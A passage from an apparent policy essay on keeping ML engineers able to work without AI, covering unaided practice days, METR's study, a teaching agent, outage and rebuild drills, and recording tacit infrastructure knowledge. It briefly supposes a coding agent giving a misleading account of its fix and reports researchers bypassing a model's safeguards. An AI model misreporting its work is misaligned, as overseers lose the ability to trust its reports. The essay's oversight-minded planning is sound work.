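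The AI bill is missing too. Kobie (2026) reports in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated...* that Amazon told its software engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI, as their use of it surged. Savings on AI would offset only part of the cost of practice. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year and their AI use another $100,000, one day a week without AI saves at most $20,000. If their output is worth exactly the $350,000 the company pays for it, losing 15% of it costs $52,500.

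### Engineers who don't want to work without AI

Some engineers would refuse to take part in training periods or rotations without AI. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset. In a February 2026 update based on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because significantly more programmers than before had declined to participate because they didn't want to work without AI.

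Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the lottery ruled out AI.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, from $150 in its earlier study. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the reluctance, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The study therefore can't show how much extra a company would have to pay.

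The missing tasks also distort any estimate of *g*. Programmers who had taken part in both studies took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. At 18%, working one day a week without AI would reduce output by 3.6% (0.2 × 0.18). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because programmers withheld the tasks on which AI would help most, and the tools have improved since.

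A company that asks for volunteers to work without AI would probably attract the people who expect least from it. They might be very good at working without AI, but their test scores would be a poor guide to what the rest of the staff can do, so the company should also test a random sample of other engineers. One day a week without AI should meet less resistance than METR's study, which asked people to do half of their tasks without it. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay, and a company could offer a well-paid block of a few weeks.

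Performance reviews need to change as well. An engineer who works without AI one day a week at *g* = 4 will look 15% less productive than an equally good colleague, so the company should lower the target or exclude practice time from it. A bonus for passing unaided tests would reward skill better than a bonus for attendance. For 200 people who earn $500,000 each, a 10% bonus would cost $10 million a year.

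Practice without AI could also attract some people to a reserve. In the model by Singh and colleagues, workers who can change employers prefer jobs that build skills other firms will pay for. The practice would therefore attract them only if other firms valued the ability to work without AI.

### AI that teaches while it works

A company could avoid most of the cost of training periods without AI by leaving the AI on and having it teach. Mehra, Suri and colleagues propose this for software developers in *Agents That Teach* (2026). They worry about the loss of incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up while struggling with a problem.

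Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent. For each change to the code, the agent records its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer seems to know, which it can first build from code the developer wrote without AI. If it finds a likely gap, it queues a question for the developer to answer at a convenient time. If the answer is weak, it gives a short lesson, then asks another question to check whether the lesson worked.

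In an example from Mehra and colleagues, a payment system retries failed messages at fixed intervals, and an agent fixes it by making the waits longer and partly random. SHIELD asks the developer to explain the main idea, finds that they only partly understand it, and provides a lesson. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from demonstrations inside Accenture, the consulting firm where they work, but have not yet tested whether developers learn anything.

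The developer in this example learns why a fix works after the agent has found it. That could help someone who has to review AI-written code. But a fallback engineer has to find the fix, which is much harder than explaining one. The questions also depend on the agent's account of its work. If an agent lowers the step size instead of removing a corrupted batch of data, SHIELD might teach the engineer why smaller steps help, and the engineer could answer every question correctly without ever looking at the data.

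Lessons from a model are an even weaker preparation for continuation, when people may have stopped trusting the models. A company that wants engineers who can take over needs periods with the AI off. Teaching agents better suit the large majority of staff outside the reserve, who will use AI every day and should understand what they approve. They could also supplement a preceptorship, where a senior engineer can notice what the agent missed.

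Developers may ignore a queue that they can open whenever they like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already offer learning modes, in which a chatbot asks questions before it helps, but Osmani writes that almost nobody uses them for real production work.

### How practice time gets lost

The most obvious way for a ban to fail is for people to use AI secretly, as happened in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. By the formula, at *g* = 4, people should produce about a quarter as much on an unaided day as on a normal one. If they produce nearly as much, they are probably using AI, or the tasks are ones where it hardly helps. Other signs of secret use are large blocks of code that appear all at once, and good practice records alongside poor results in supervised tests.

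The Regional Aviation Safety Group–Pan America (RASG-PA) urges airlines to dispel pilots' fear of being punished for flying manually, and to accept more variation in the flight data of crews who are practising. ML managers should similarly expect slow and clumsy work on days without AI, and keep it out of performance reviews.

People may also obey the ban but save difficult work for days when they have AI, as some of METR's programmers did when they chose which tasks to submit. The practice log will then show many small edits and documentation tasks but few diagnosed faults, and nearly everyone will finish on time. A company can prevent this by assigning the tasks, either at random from the real backlog or from a stock of planted faults. It needs to keep renewing that stock because familiar exercises may not measure real skill, a problem the FAA warns about in many of the exercises pilots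 fly by hand.

One pilot who examines others for the FAA told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the chance of an error. Engineers and researchers could likewise switch AI back on as early as the rules allow, so a test of unaided ability should keep it off until the end.

Deadlines are probably the most common threat to practice without AI. If a team schedules 46 unaided days a year but cancels 20 of them before product launches, it practises on only 26, so *f* is about 0.11 instead of 0.2. A gap between days scheduled and days held, especially in the weeks before a launch, suggests this is happening. Managers should have to reschedule each cancelled day within a month and report the number of days scheduled and held to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. A rotation is harder to cancel one day at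 a time, but a company in a hurry may call the whole group back.

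## Drills in running and rebuilding systems without AI

An AI-off drill tests whether a whole team could take over a system immediately, using the manuals, passwords and machines it has now. This goes beyond the weekly practice day, which tests whether one engineer can still trace a fault. A team of excellent debuggers can fail the drill because the setup guide is behind a login that has stopped working, or because the only colleague who knows how to allocate the chips is on holiday.

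### How engineers have lost access to AI so far

Most losses of access have lasted minutes or hours. A fault on 28 April 2026 disrupted Claude's chat site and log-ins to Claude Code for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). Anthropic took almost three and a half hours to clear the errors of 17 February, according to its *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). On 10 June 2025, errors disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for more than ten hours. Outages are also frequent. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* lists 95 for Claude from January 2026 to about April, including minor faults.

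*Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) records that errors affected all of Anthropic's main models at once, so switching from one Claude model to another did not help. Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, and service looked normal again an hour later. For outages this short, buying access to a second supplier is still the better option.

The US government caused a much longer loss of access in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone,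 according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

More than a hundred technology and security executives complained of losing the best models and asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The ban did not cover Anthropic's older models or other suppliers, so it forced nobody to work without AI.

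The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the company had been able to check nationality, some of its engineers might have kept access to the newest model while their colleagues lost it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that such a blunt restriction could "fracture teams". An ordinary outage can also divide a team. On 15 April, engineers already logged in to Claude Code could keep working while others couldn't log in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026).

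A government can also cut off access to one supplier indefinitely. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using any of Anthropic's products. There is still no public case of a company doing ML work for months without any AI, so a drill for continuation cannot be modelled on a known case, as a drill for outages can.

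### What Google found by breaking its own systems

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, is the best model for such a drill. Reliability engineers founded it in 2006 and began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012, when the article *Weathering the Unexpected* described it, the programme had become an annual companywide event lasting several days. Organisers shut down live systems and barred key experts and leaders from helping.

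In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking a data centre offline. Because the imaginary earthquake was so close, it disconnected the headquarters as well, which cut off the services that teams had moved to their own workstations. The outage also broke the authentication systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting them depended on a system that was down.

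None of these failures came from a lack of skill. In the same way, an ML company might discover that only an agent has permission to restart the job scheduler, or that people can search the manuals only through a chatbot.

Repeating the exercise showed whether Google had fixed earlier problems. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people called in during the next drill, and Google learned that the line held only 40. In another test, a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without the usual approvers. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

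Google's disaster-recovery exercise, DiRT, took hundreds of staff several days and caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Google limited the damage by having technical staff from several teams review each test, requiring a plan to undo it, and running a command centre that could stop it. A team that knew its service would fail could say so and skip the test, but a team that expected to pass still had to take it. The same rule would be useful in ML drills, because a manager who is sure the team could cope without AI has an obvious reason to avoid a test that might show otherwise.

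Few companies would start by breaking live systems, and DZone reports a 2026 industry survey that found deliberate failure tests on them remain uncommon. Google started with small, safe tests that individual teams wrote, and some of the tests were not very useful. No published drill of this kind seems to have been run with AI coding tools switched off.

### Rehearsing work that nobody does any more

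The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then tried to restore it. Officers once fixed a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars, but satellite navigation made this unnecessary. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* dates the Academy's cut to the late 1990s and the end of training in the fleet to 2006. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped to run the Academy's navigation department, told KSL that the training returned because "there's no backup." The Navy brought it back for ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed it in 2015.

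The Academy's new teaching was three hours within a navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Michigan Public (2016) reported that in early 2016 hardly anyone in one class of 20 had ever found a position by the stars. Three hours is enough time to explain the method but not to become skilled at it. Nearly 600 midshipmen also saw celestial navigation used on summer cruises. The closest thing to a drill was a yacht race to Bermuda, in which the Academy's sailing team used satellite navigation only for the first 50 miles and then had to find the island by the stars.

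The Navy's equipment lagged behind its teaching. In a July 2016 letter, senators complained that the Navy still didn't require ships to keep updated paper charts aboard (U.S. Senate, 2016). A sailor who can measure a star's angle but has no chart is in much the same position as an ML engineer who can write a training loop but has no offline copy of the software library it uses. The Navy's task is easier in one respect, because the stars barely move from decade to decade, while ML tools change every year.

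US nuclear weapons designers have a problem closer to that of ML engineers, since they must stay able to design and build something very complicated. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and most of its weapons work has been maintaining and refurbishing old designs. Congress therefore created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016. The program exercises the whole process from first concept to production, through design work, prototypes and flight tests without a nuclear explosion. The law also requires the weapons laboratories to pass direct experience from one generation of designers to the next.

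Congress gave the programme about $70 million in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.6% of a nuclear weapons budget of about $12.5 billion. The same share of an AI company's $5 billion research budget would provide about $28 million a year for rebuilding exercises. The programme is a precedent for exercising the whole process, but much of its work is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much skill it has preserved.

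### Drills that a bank cannot skip

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the computer systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Regulators also select some firms for a simulated attack on live systems, normally every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team knows about it, so the staff who defend the systems respond as they would to a real intruder. The results stay confidential.

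DORA's rules on suppliers are more relevant to a loss of AI. A financial firm that depends on a technology supplier for a critical function must have a tested plan for leaving that supplier, so a bank that relies on an AI company for such a function is already legally required to prepare for losing it. But the bank can meet this requirement by planning to move to another AI company, so DORA doesn't ensure that staff can work without AI. A government that wanted to require AI-off drills could copy DORA's schedule and its use of surprise tests, but would have to set new criteria for passing.

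### A ladder of drills for ML

The ladder of drills below is an illustration based on these precedents. No company has published one like it, and the staffing, times and pass marks are judgements that should be revised after the first year of drills. Each team includes one organiser, or two for incident response. The middle three compute figures assume $7.50 an hour per chip, the upper end of the March 2026 price range for a B200.

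| Drill | People and working days | Compute | Pass mark |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 7 people, half a day | None | Team gives a workable first step for every event and finds every document and password |
| Incident response | 7 people, 1 day | $1,000 | Jobs run again within six hours and no saved work is lost |
| Repair of planted faults | 5 people, 3 days | $3,600 | Team fixes two of three faults and leaves a sound program alone |
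| Rebuilding one component | 5 people, 10 days | $4,800 | New version passes hidden tests at half the old speed or better |
| Small language model from an empty repository | 9 people, 20 days | $20,000 | Model matches GPT-2, and an outsider can repeat the training |

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes an emergency and the team explains what it would do. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, suggests telling the team that its AI operations tools are down and that it must investigate a fault by hand. An ML team could rehearse a version of the June order in which half of its members lose access to the newest model at nine o'clock and everyone loses access to the supplier at noon. Team members should open each manual and log in to each machine, because saying they would look something up doesn't show that they can. As a safeguard, nobody changes a live system.

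In the incident-response drill, the team has to restart failed jobs on a test cluster of 16 chips. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) describes research in which people who received a wrong diagnosis from AI did much worse than people working without AI. Organisers could therefore start by giving the team a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an agent, then switch the agent off.

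Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Reed's *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* describes an autopilot that corrects for a damaged rudder until it reaches its limit and disconnects, and the aircraft suddenly veers off. Software that restarts crashed training jobs on spare machines can hide a run of chip failures until no spares are left. A drill could begin at that point. Organisers should use an isolated copy of the system, write down how to undo every change, and give one person the authority to stop the drill. The fault must also be fairly easy to fix, since a hard fault that Claude fixed in two hours would normally take Anthropic's engineers two to three days.

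To test repair, organisers give the team four small training programs, one sound and three with a planted fault each, such as a missing division or a corrupted batch of data. If passing means fixing at least two of the three faults, a team with a 60% chance of fixing any given fault will pass about 65% of the time, and a team with a 30% chance will pass about 22% of the time. One pass is weak evidence of skill, so a team should repeat the drill with new faults. Organisers should keep the faulty code and data on separate storage and delete them afterwards, because a planted fault that got into a real training run could cost far more than the drill.

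The program that saves a model during training and restores it after a crash is a good component to rebuild. The team gets a written specification but not the existing code. In a hidden test, organisers stop a training run halfway and restart it, and the loss should continue as it would have without the interruption. If the team fails, the specification may be at fault rather than the engineers, which the company also needs to know. The new version should pass the normal review before anyone puts it into real use.

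Training a small language model is the only one of the five drills that covers the whole process. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight chips for $672. His nanochat, roughly 8,000 lines of code released in October 2025, trains a weaker chatbot in about four hours for about $100. A team's own first version would be slower. If each run cost three times Karpathy's $672, ten full attempts would cost about $20,000.

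The team starts with no code of its own, but it may use ordinary public software libraries and offline manuals. Organisers should cap the spending, check the licences on the training data, and provide machines that have no AI on them and can't download nanochat. In a real emergency, the team should download it. The team passes if its model matches GPT-2's published score on a standard test and a colleague from outside the team can repeat the training from the team's notes.

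The main cost is people's time. At $2,000 a day for an experienced engineer, the nine people in the last drill cost $360,000, or 18 times as much as the chips. If each of the four 50-person teams in the example reserve ran the first three drills twice a year and the last two once, the reserve would use about 1,120 working days a year, or 2.5% of its members' time, and spend about $2.4 million including compute. Preparing the faults and hidden tests would cost extra. If members already have a day a week for unassisted practice, they can do the drills on some of those days, so the company need not lose any more output.

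Each member would spend only about five days a year in drills and help build a small language model about once every six years. Drills on this scale can show what a team is missing, but its members still need the weekly practice to maintain their skills.

### What a passed drill does not prove

Training a small model does not show that a team could run a frontier training job. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a job on eight chips would have one about every nine months. The team could finish the drill without handling any hardware failures, while on a large cluster it would face several a day.

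Organisers can partly make up for this by replaying the records of real failures, or by borrowing a few thousand chips from a large cluster for an afternoon between jobs. At $7.50 an hour each, 4,000 chips for four hours would cost $120,000, so a drill on that scale would probably run once a year at most. The small model is a much better test for a continuation team that plans to run only a modest system.

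Preparing for a specific drill makes a team look more capable than it is. A team that knows the date can print the manuals, cancel holidays and send its best people. Organisers can announce a two-month window instead of a day, choose participants at random, and remove the most knowledgeable one at the start, as Google did. They should compare only first attempts at unfamiliar faults. If teams pass every scheduled drill but do badly in surprise ones, the scheduled results overstate how well they can work without AI.

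Even a team that passes surprise drills may be unable to maintain the company's existing code, because AI has written too much of it. Suppose the code is five million lines long and an engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour. A team of 50, reading six hours a day, would need about 11 weeks to read it all once, before changing any of it. At that pace, one engineer could read a codebase the size of nanochat in less than a week. A continuation team would therefore do better with the small handwritten system that a rotation group could maintain.

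A fallback team doesn't have that choice, because in an outage it has to repair whatever the company is running. Such repairs may be common, since four in five organisations in a recent survey had suffered outages caused by AI-written code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Organisers should take some of the faults for a fallback drill from recent AI-written changes that nobody on the team has read. If the team can't work out how that code fits together in three days, more practice on tidy exercises is unlikely to help, and the company may have to simplify the code before it can count on anyone to repair it by hand.

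## Writing down what infrastructure engineers know

A drill can show that a manual is missing or wrong, but writing a good one is hard because much of what infrastructure engineers know is tacit, and experts can be mistaken about which details matter. Physicists had both problems with a laser in the early 1970s.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of high-pressure gas laser, in 1970. It was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing roughly £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

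Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

One cause of failure was the length of a wire, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People with only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, so the wire to the electrode was too long. The laser needed a very short pulse, and a longer wire has more inductance, which slows changes in current. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how close together they had to be.

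Written information could also make building a laser look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be followed very precisely. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The experts didn't fully understand their own lasers, so they could leave out something essential or insist on something unnecessary without meaning to mislead anyone.

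*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case, in which Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. Personal contact between the scientists was again important.

### The same gaps in ML

Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments and mistakes as it goes, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. At step 18,500 its engineers cut the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from 8,192 sequences to 7,680. Marin had lost one of its four groups of chips, and the batch had to divide evenly among the remaining three. The engineers changed it back 2,510 steps later. Someone who saw only the settings might think that the smaller batch had helped the model learn.

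Another of Marin's settings could mislead a reader in the way the electrode equations did. Training programs often limit the length of the gradient, *g*, so that one bad batch can't change the model too much:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Marin's engineers lowered the limit on gradient length, *c*, from 1.0 to 0.2 because gradients were usually about 0.2 long and much longer ones often preceded a spike, a sudden jump in the loss. The spikes continued until the engineers added QK-Norm, which keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large. An engineer who copied the 0.2 limit without its history would not know that it had failed to stop the spikes.

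Reading a loss curve also takes experience. Near step 190,000 of the same project, Marin's training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text didn't change. An unstable model should have done worse on both, so the engineers suspected the order of the training data. Their program had shuffled *N* pieces of data by sending position *x* to

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

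With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1 the order doesn't change, so similar documents stored next to each other can end up in the same batch. Marin switched to a more thorough shuffle, and the problem disappeared.

A hardware fault can also look like a bug or a bad batch of data, because a damaged chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta counted only six such cases in its Llama 3 training run. They are rare enough that an engineer could easily spend days rewriting correct code before trying the same step on another machine.

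### Instructions and reasons

| Form of record | What it captures | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Day-by-day logbook | The order of events, including failed fixes | Anything the whole shift already knew |
| Chronicle or retrospective | How a problem developed and what solved it | Confusion that the writer later forgot |
| Public issue tracker | Discussion before and after a decision | A clear account of how the decisions fit together |
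| Long training guide | General methods and calculations | One company's machines and software |
| Decision record | The options people rejected, and why | What happened afterwards |
| Incident review | The cause and repair of one failure | Near misses and everyday judgement |
| Interview with a departing engineer | Habits and suspicions nobody wrote down | Anything the interviewer didn't ask about |

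Meta kept a 114-page logbook while training OPT-175B, a language model, on about 1,000 chips in late 2021. It released the logbook so that other researchers could build on the work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and many entries are understandably short. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." These are instructions for a colleague who already knows what 12.52a is and what is wrong with machine 68.

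Another entry includes a reason: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." A newcomer can apply this reason to situations the logbook doesn't cover. For example, if finding the faulty machine would take two hours, the delay would cost $5,000, so it may be better to replace every suspect machine and diagnose them later.

Even a long logbook can leave basic questions open, such as how long a training run lasted. The technical notes in *OPT-175B* count 63 calendar days from the start of the run to its end, but also cite a figure of 56 days from one of the run's engineers. The notes' author had not searched the logbook for an explanation of the seven-day difference. A one-page summary of the main events would make such a logbook much easier to use.

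Hundreds of researchers collaborated to build BLOOM, an open model of similar size (BigScience Workshop, 2024, *BLOOM*). They trained it on 384 chips, with 32 spares, between March and July 2022. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists chronicles of the main run and of experiments in 2021 with a 108-billion-parameter model. The earlier chronicles are worth keeping because a record of only the final run would leave out much of what the team tried before settling on a design.

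Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* sum up one experiment as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Z-loss is a small penalty that discourages a model from producing extreme outputs. An engineer who reads this knows to use z-loss, but someone trying to simplify the code might reasonably remove a feature that is merely "not harmful".

The retrospective on Marin's smaller 8B model gives a much better reason to keep z-loss. The engineers had left it out for simplicity. Late in training the loss began to rise slowly, and neither resetting the optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into updates) nor removing another penalty helped. Detailed measurements then showed that the numbers in the model's last layer were growing out of control, and adding z-loss stopped the growth.

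A company should keep both early and later accounts of a problem, because they are useful for different things. In an informal account of the 32B run, an engineer at Marin wrote "I dunno why" about a spike from which the loss never fully recovered. The later retrospective traces the problem to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, but leaves out how puzzling it looked at the time. After the repair, the model needed 6.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training to catch up according to the first account, and about 10 billion according to the second.

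Sometimes engineers find a remedy but no cause. Bekman and Foreman (2024) report in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* that Google's PaLM team got past dozens of irregular spikes by going back to an earlier copy of the model and skipping some data. In such cases, engineers should record that the cause is unknown. Somebody may find it later, as happened with the *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* run, whose spikes came from a bad random starting point, according to its notes.

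Long guides are more useful to engineers who are new to large-scale training. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model, and consists mostly of practical advice from real runs. *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, shows how to calculate whether a job will spend most of its time computing or moving data between chips. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how its team restarted a run after a trillion tokens because chips that each held part of the model had mistakenly started from the same random numbers. None of these guides explains how to restart a particular company's job scheduler.

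Decision records and incident reviews, both common in software engineering, can fill that gap if people write them while they still remember the alternatives. Interviews with departing staff come last, and their usefulness depends heavily on the questions. "What should we know?" is probably a poor one, since experts don't always realise what they know. It would be better to record the engineer's screen as they diagnose an old failure aloud. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that laboratories make videos of procedures with comments from experienced researchers, but warn that these are expensive to make and hard to standardise.

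### Testing a record on a newcomer

The procedure below is a suggestion based on these cases, and no AI company has published results from one like it.

A company should start with the systems that the fewest people understand. To find them, it can ask every engineer whom they would call if a system broke. Collins found all seven British laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser. A questionnaire to every physics department found three, a check of grant applications found four, and a search of the literature found one. An official list of system owners may also be incomplete.

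Suppose one engineer in eight leaves each year, as in the example reserve. If only one person understands a system, there is a 33% chance that they will leave within three years (1 − 0.875³). If two people understand it, and one leaving doesn't affect whether the other does, the chance that both leave in that time is about 11%. Training a second person therefore cuts the risk of losing everyone who understands the system by about two-thirds, before anyone writes anything down.

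Each entry in the record should give the decision, the reason, what people tried first, how sure the writer is and what would change the decision. The entry for Marin's batch size would need only a few lines: "We use 7,680 because we have three groups of chips and the batch must divide by three. We did not choose it for quality. We will go back to 8,192 when the fourth group returns."

Failed attempts are worth recording, even though they take extra space. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures predicted better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. The study shows that discarded results can contain useful information, though it tested a computer model rather than engineers reading a logbook.

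The record should also include how often a procedure works. One of Collins's scientists said that large lasers ran perhaps one day in five. After a first failure, a newcomer who knows this won't take apart a machine that has nothing wrong with it.

A competent engineer who has never worked on the system then rebuilds it, or one component of it, using only the record. They work without AI because an agent might fill a gap from its general knowledge, and nobody would notice that the record was incomplete. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) tests whether agents can fill in steps missing from astronomy papers. Whenever the engineer has been stuck for an hour, they send the expert a written question, which shows where the record needs revising. Unlike the rebuilding drills, which test a team, this exercise tests the record.

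A second newcomer has to test the revised version, because the first one now knows the answers. If the expert spends 15 days on all this at $2,000 a day, and two junior engineers spend ten days each at $1,000 a day, one system would cost $50,000 and twenty would cost $1 million. The rebuilds, like the drills, could use practice time the company had already scheduled.

### Secrecy, age and AI-written records

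Scientists who want to stay ahead have reasons to leave things out of their records. A member of the laboratory that invented the TEA laser told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. An AI company has at least as much to protect, since a competitor with a list of its failed experiments could avoid repeating them. The fullest records will therefore stay inside companies, and most public ones will come from open projects that train smaller models.

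Secrets are also hard to remove from a detailed record. The OPT-175B logbook refers to Meta's computing supplier only as "cloud" or "CSP". The notes in *OPT-175B* identify the supplier as Microsoft Azure, because a companion logbook names the same tools with "azure" in place of "cloud". An attacker could learn from such a record which machines matter most and which alarms engineers usually ignore. The record should never contain passwords, and few people should have access to it. But a fallback team needs a protected offline copy that it can open during an outage.

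Settings go out of date quickly, as Marin's 7,680 did, but the reason for choosing it will still apply the next time a group of chips disappears. A company can keep a record fairly current by refusing any change to an important setting that doesn't come with a new reason. It should also delete pages about systems it no longer runs, or newcomers will waste time on them.

Keeping a good record doesn't necessarily require a large staff. Marin's team trained the 32B model while working mostly on other projects, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But people forget, and Marin warns that its 8B retrospective, written after the run, may contain small errors. Brief notes made the same day are more reliable than a long account written months later. Having no record can also take up an expert's time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and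 conference appearances had halted development for a year.

An agent that makes most of the changes to a system could also write the logbook at almost no cost, but nobody may read it until an emergency. Summaries can also make a guess sound certain, so that "a lower learning rate might help" becomes "lower the learning rate". *Notes2Skills* (2026), which addresses this problem in laboratory notebooks, argues that an AI system using them must preserve the scientist's doubts. Its method can't recover what the scientist never wrote down.

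A record may be accurate even though nobody understands it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs as "verified but not understood" until people can explain and criticise them and reproduce the argument without the machine. A company could likewise require a named engineer to explain, without AI, each important entry in its records. The reserve should also keep its own notes on anything it might need to rebuild, in case the company stops trusting its models.

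### Why people still need to practise

Collins argues that all knowledge, even in algebra, depends partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. The laser only partly supports this, because once somebody had noticed that the wire was too long, anyone could write down the correct length. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but when an American laboratory decided to build a laser from it, its scientists first phoned the authors.

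ML engineers have an advantage over the laser builders because they can copy software exactly, but they can't copy a cluster's ageing chips or record an unexpected fault before it happens. A good record will therefore probably help more with rebuilding a system than with diagnosing its faults.

Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly that scientists acquire unwritten expertise by doing research, so a profession that hands its research to AI will eventually stop producing experts. They want trainees to run experiments and reproduce known results, even where a model has already predicted the outcome correctly, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. Their position paper includes no trial of such training.

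*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against preserving inefficient work just to preserve jobs, and compares AI systems to instruments that scientists use without understanding every transistor. It also says scientists should be able to verify AI-generated results and recognise when a model has failed. The two positions are compatible if trainees reproduce a few results, chosen for what they teach, and leave routine work to AI.

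Records can supply material for that practice. An instructor could show trainees Marin's two loss curves around step 190,000, ask them for the likely cause and the next test, and only then hand out the retrospective. Such cases would supplement the planted faults. A company's own incident reviews would be the best source, since trainees may already have read the public ones.

Trainees learn more if they can run the test they propose, so the company should also keep the model, code and data from just before each failure. A full saved copy of BLOOM takes up 2.3 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $46 a month. Restarting a model that size would occupy hundreds of chips, so most of the exercises would have to come from smaller runs.

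## Public money for academic compute and doctoral training

Universities could maintain part of a reserve of people able to work without AI because they are already paid to teach. A month spent tracing a fault in a training run would delay a doctoral student's thesis, but if a junior engineer spent that month, it might delay a product launch. Academics can also publish their failures and examine a company's models without working for it. Universities could train independent checkers, and their researchers already work at roughly the scale a continuation team could manage, though a university could hardly take over a company's systems during an outage.

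Governments fund academic compute mostly for goals such as letting more researchers work on AI and using AI to speed up science, rather than to keep researchers able to work without it. IFP makes 23 recommendations to prepare the US for automated AI research, and none of their headings mentions doctorates or academic compute. In the closest recommendation, IFP asks two research agencies to fund work on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers are doing.

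### Why compute alone is not enough

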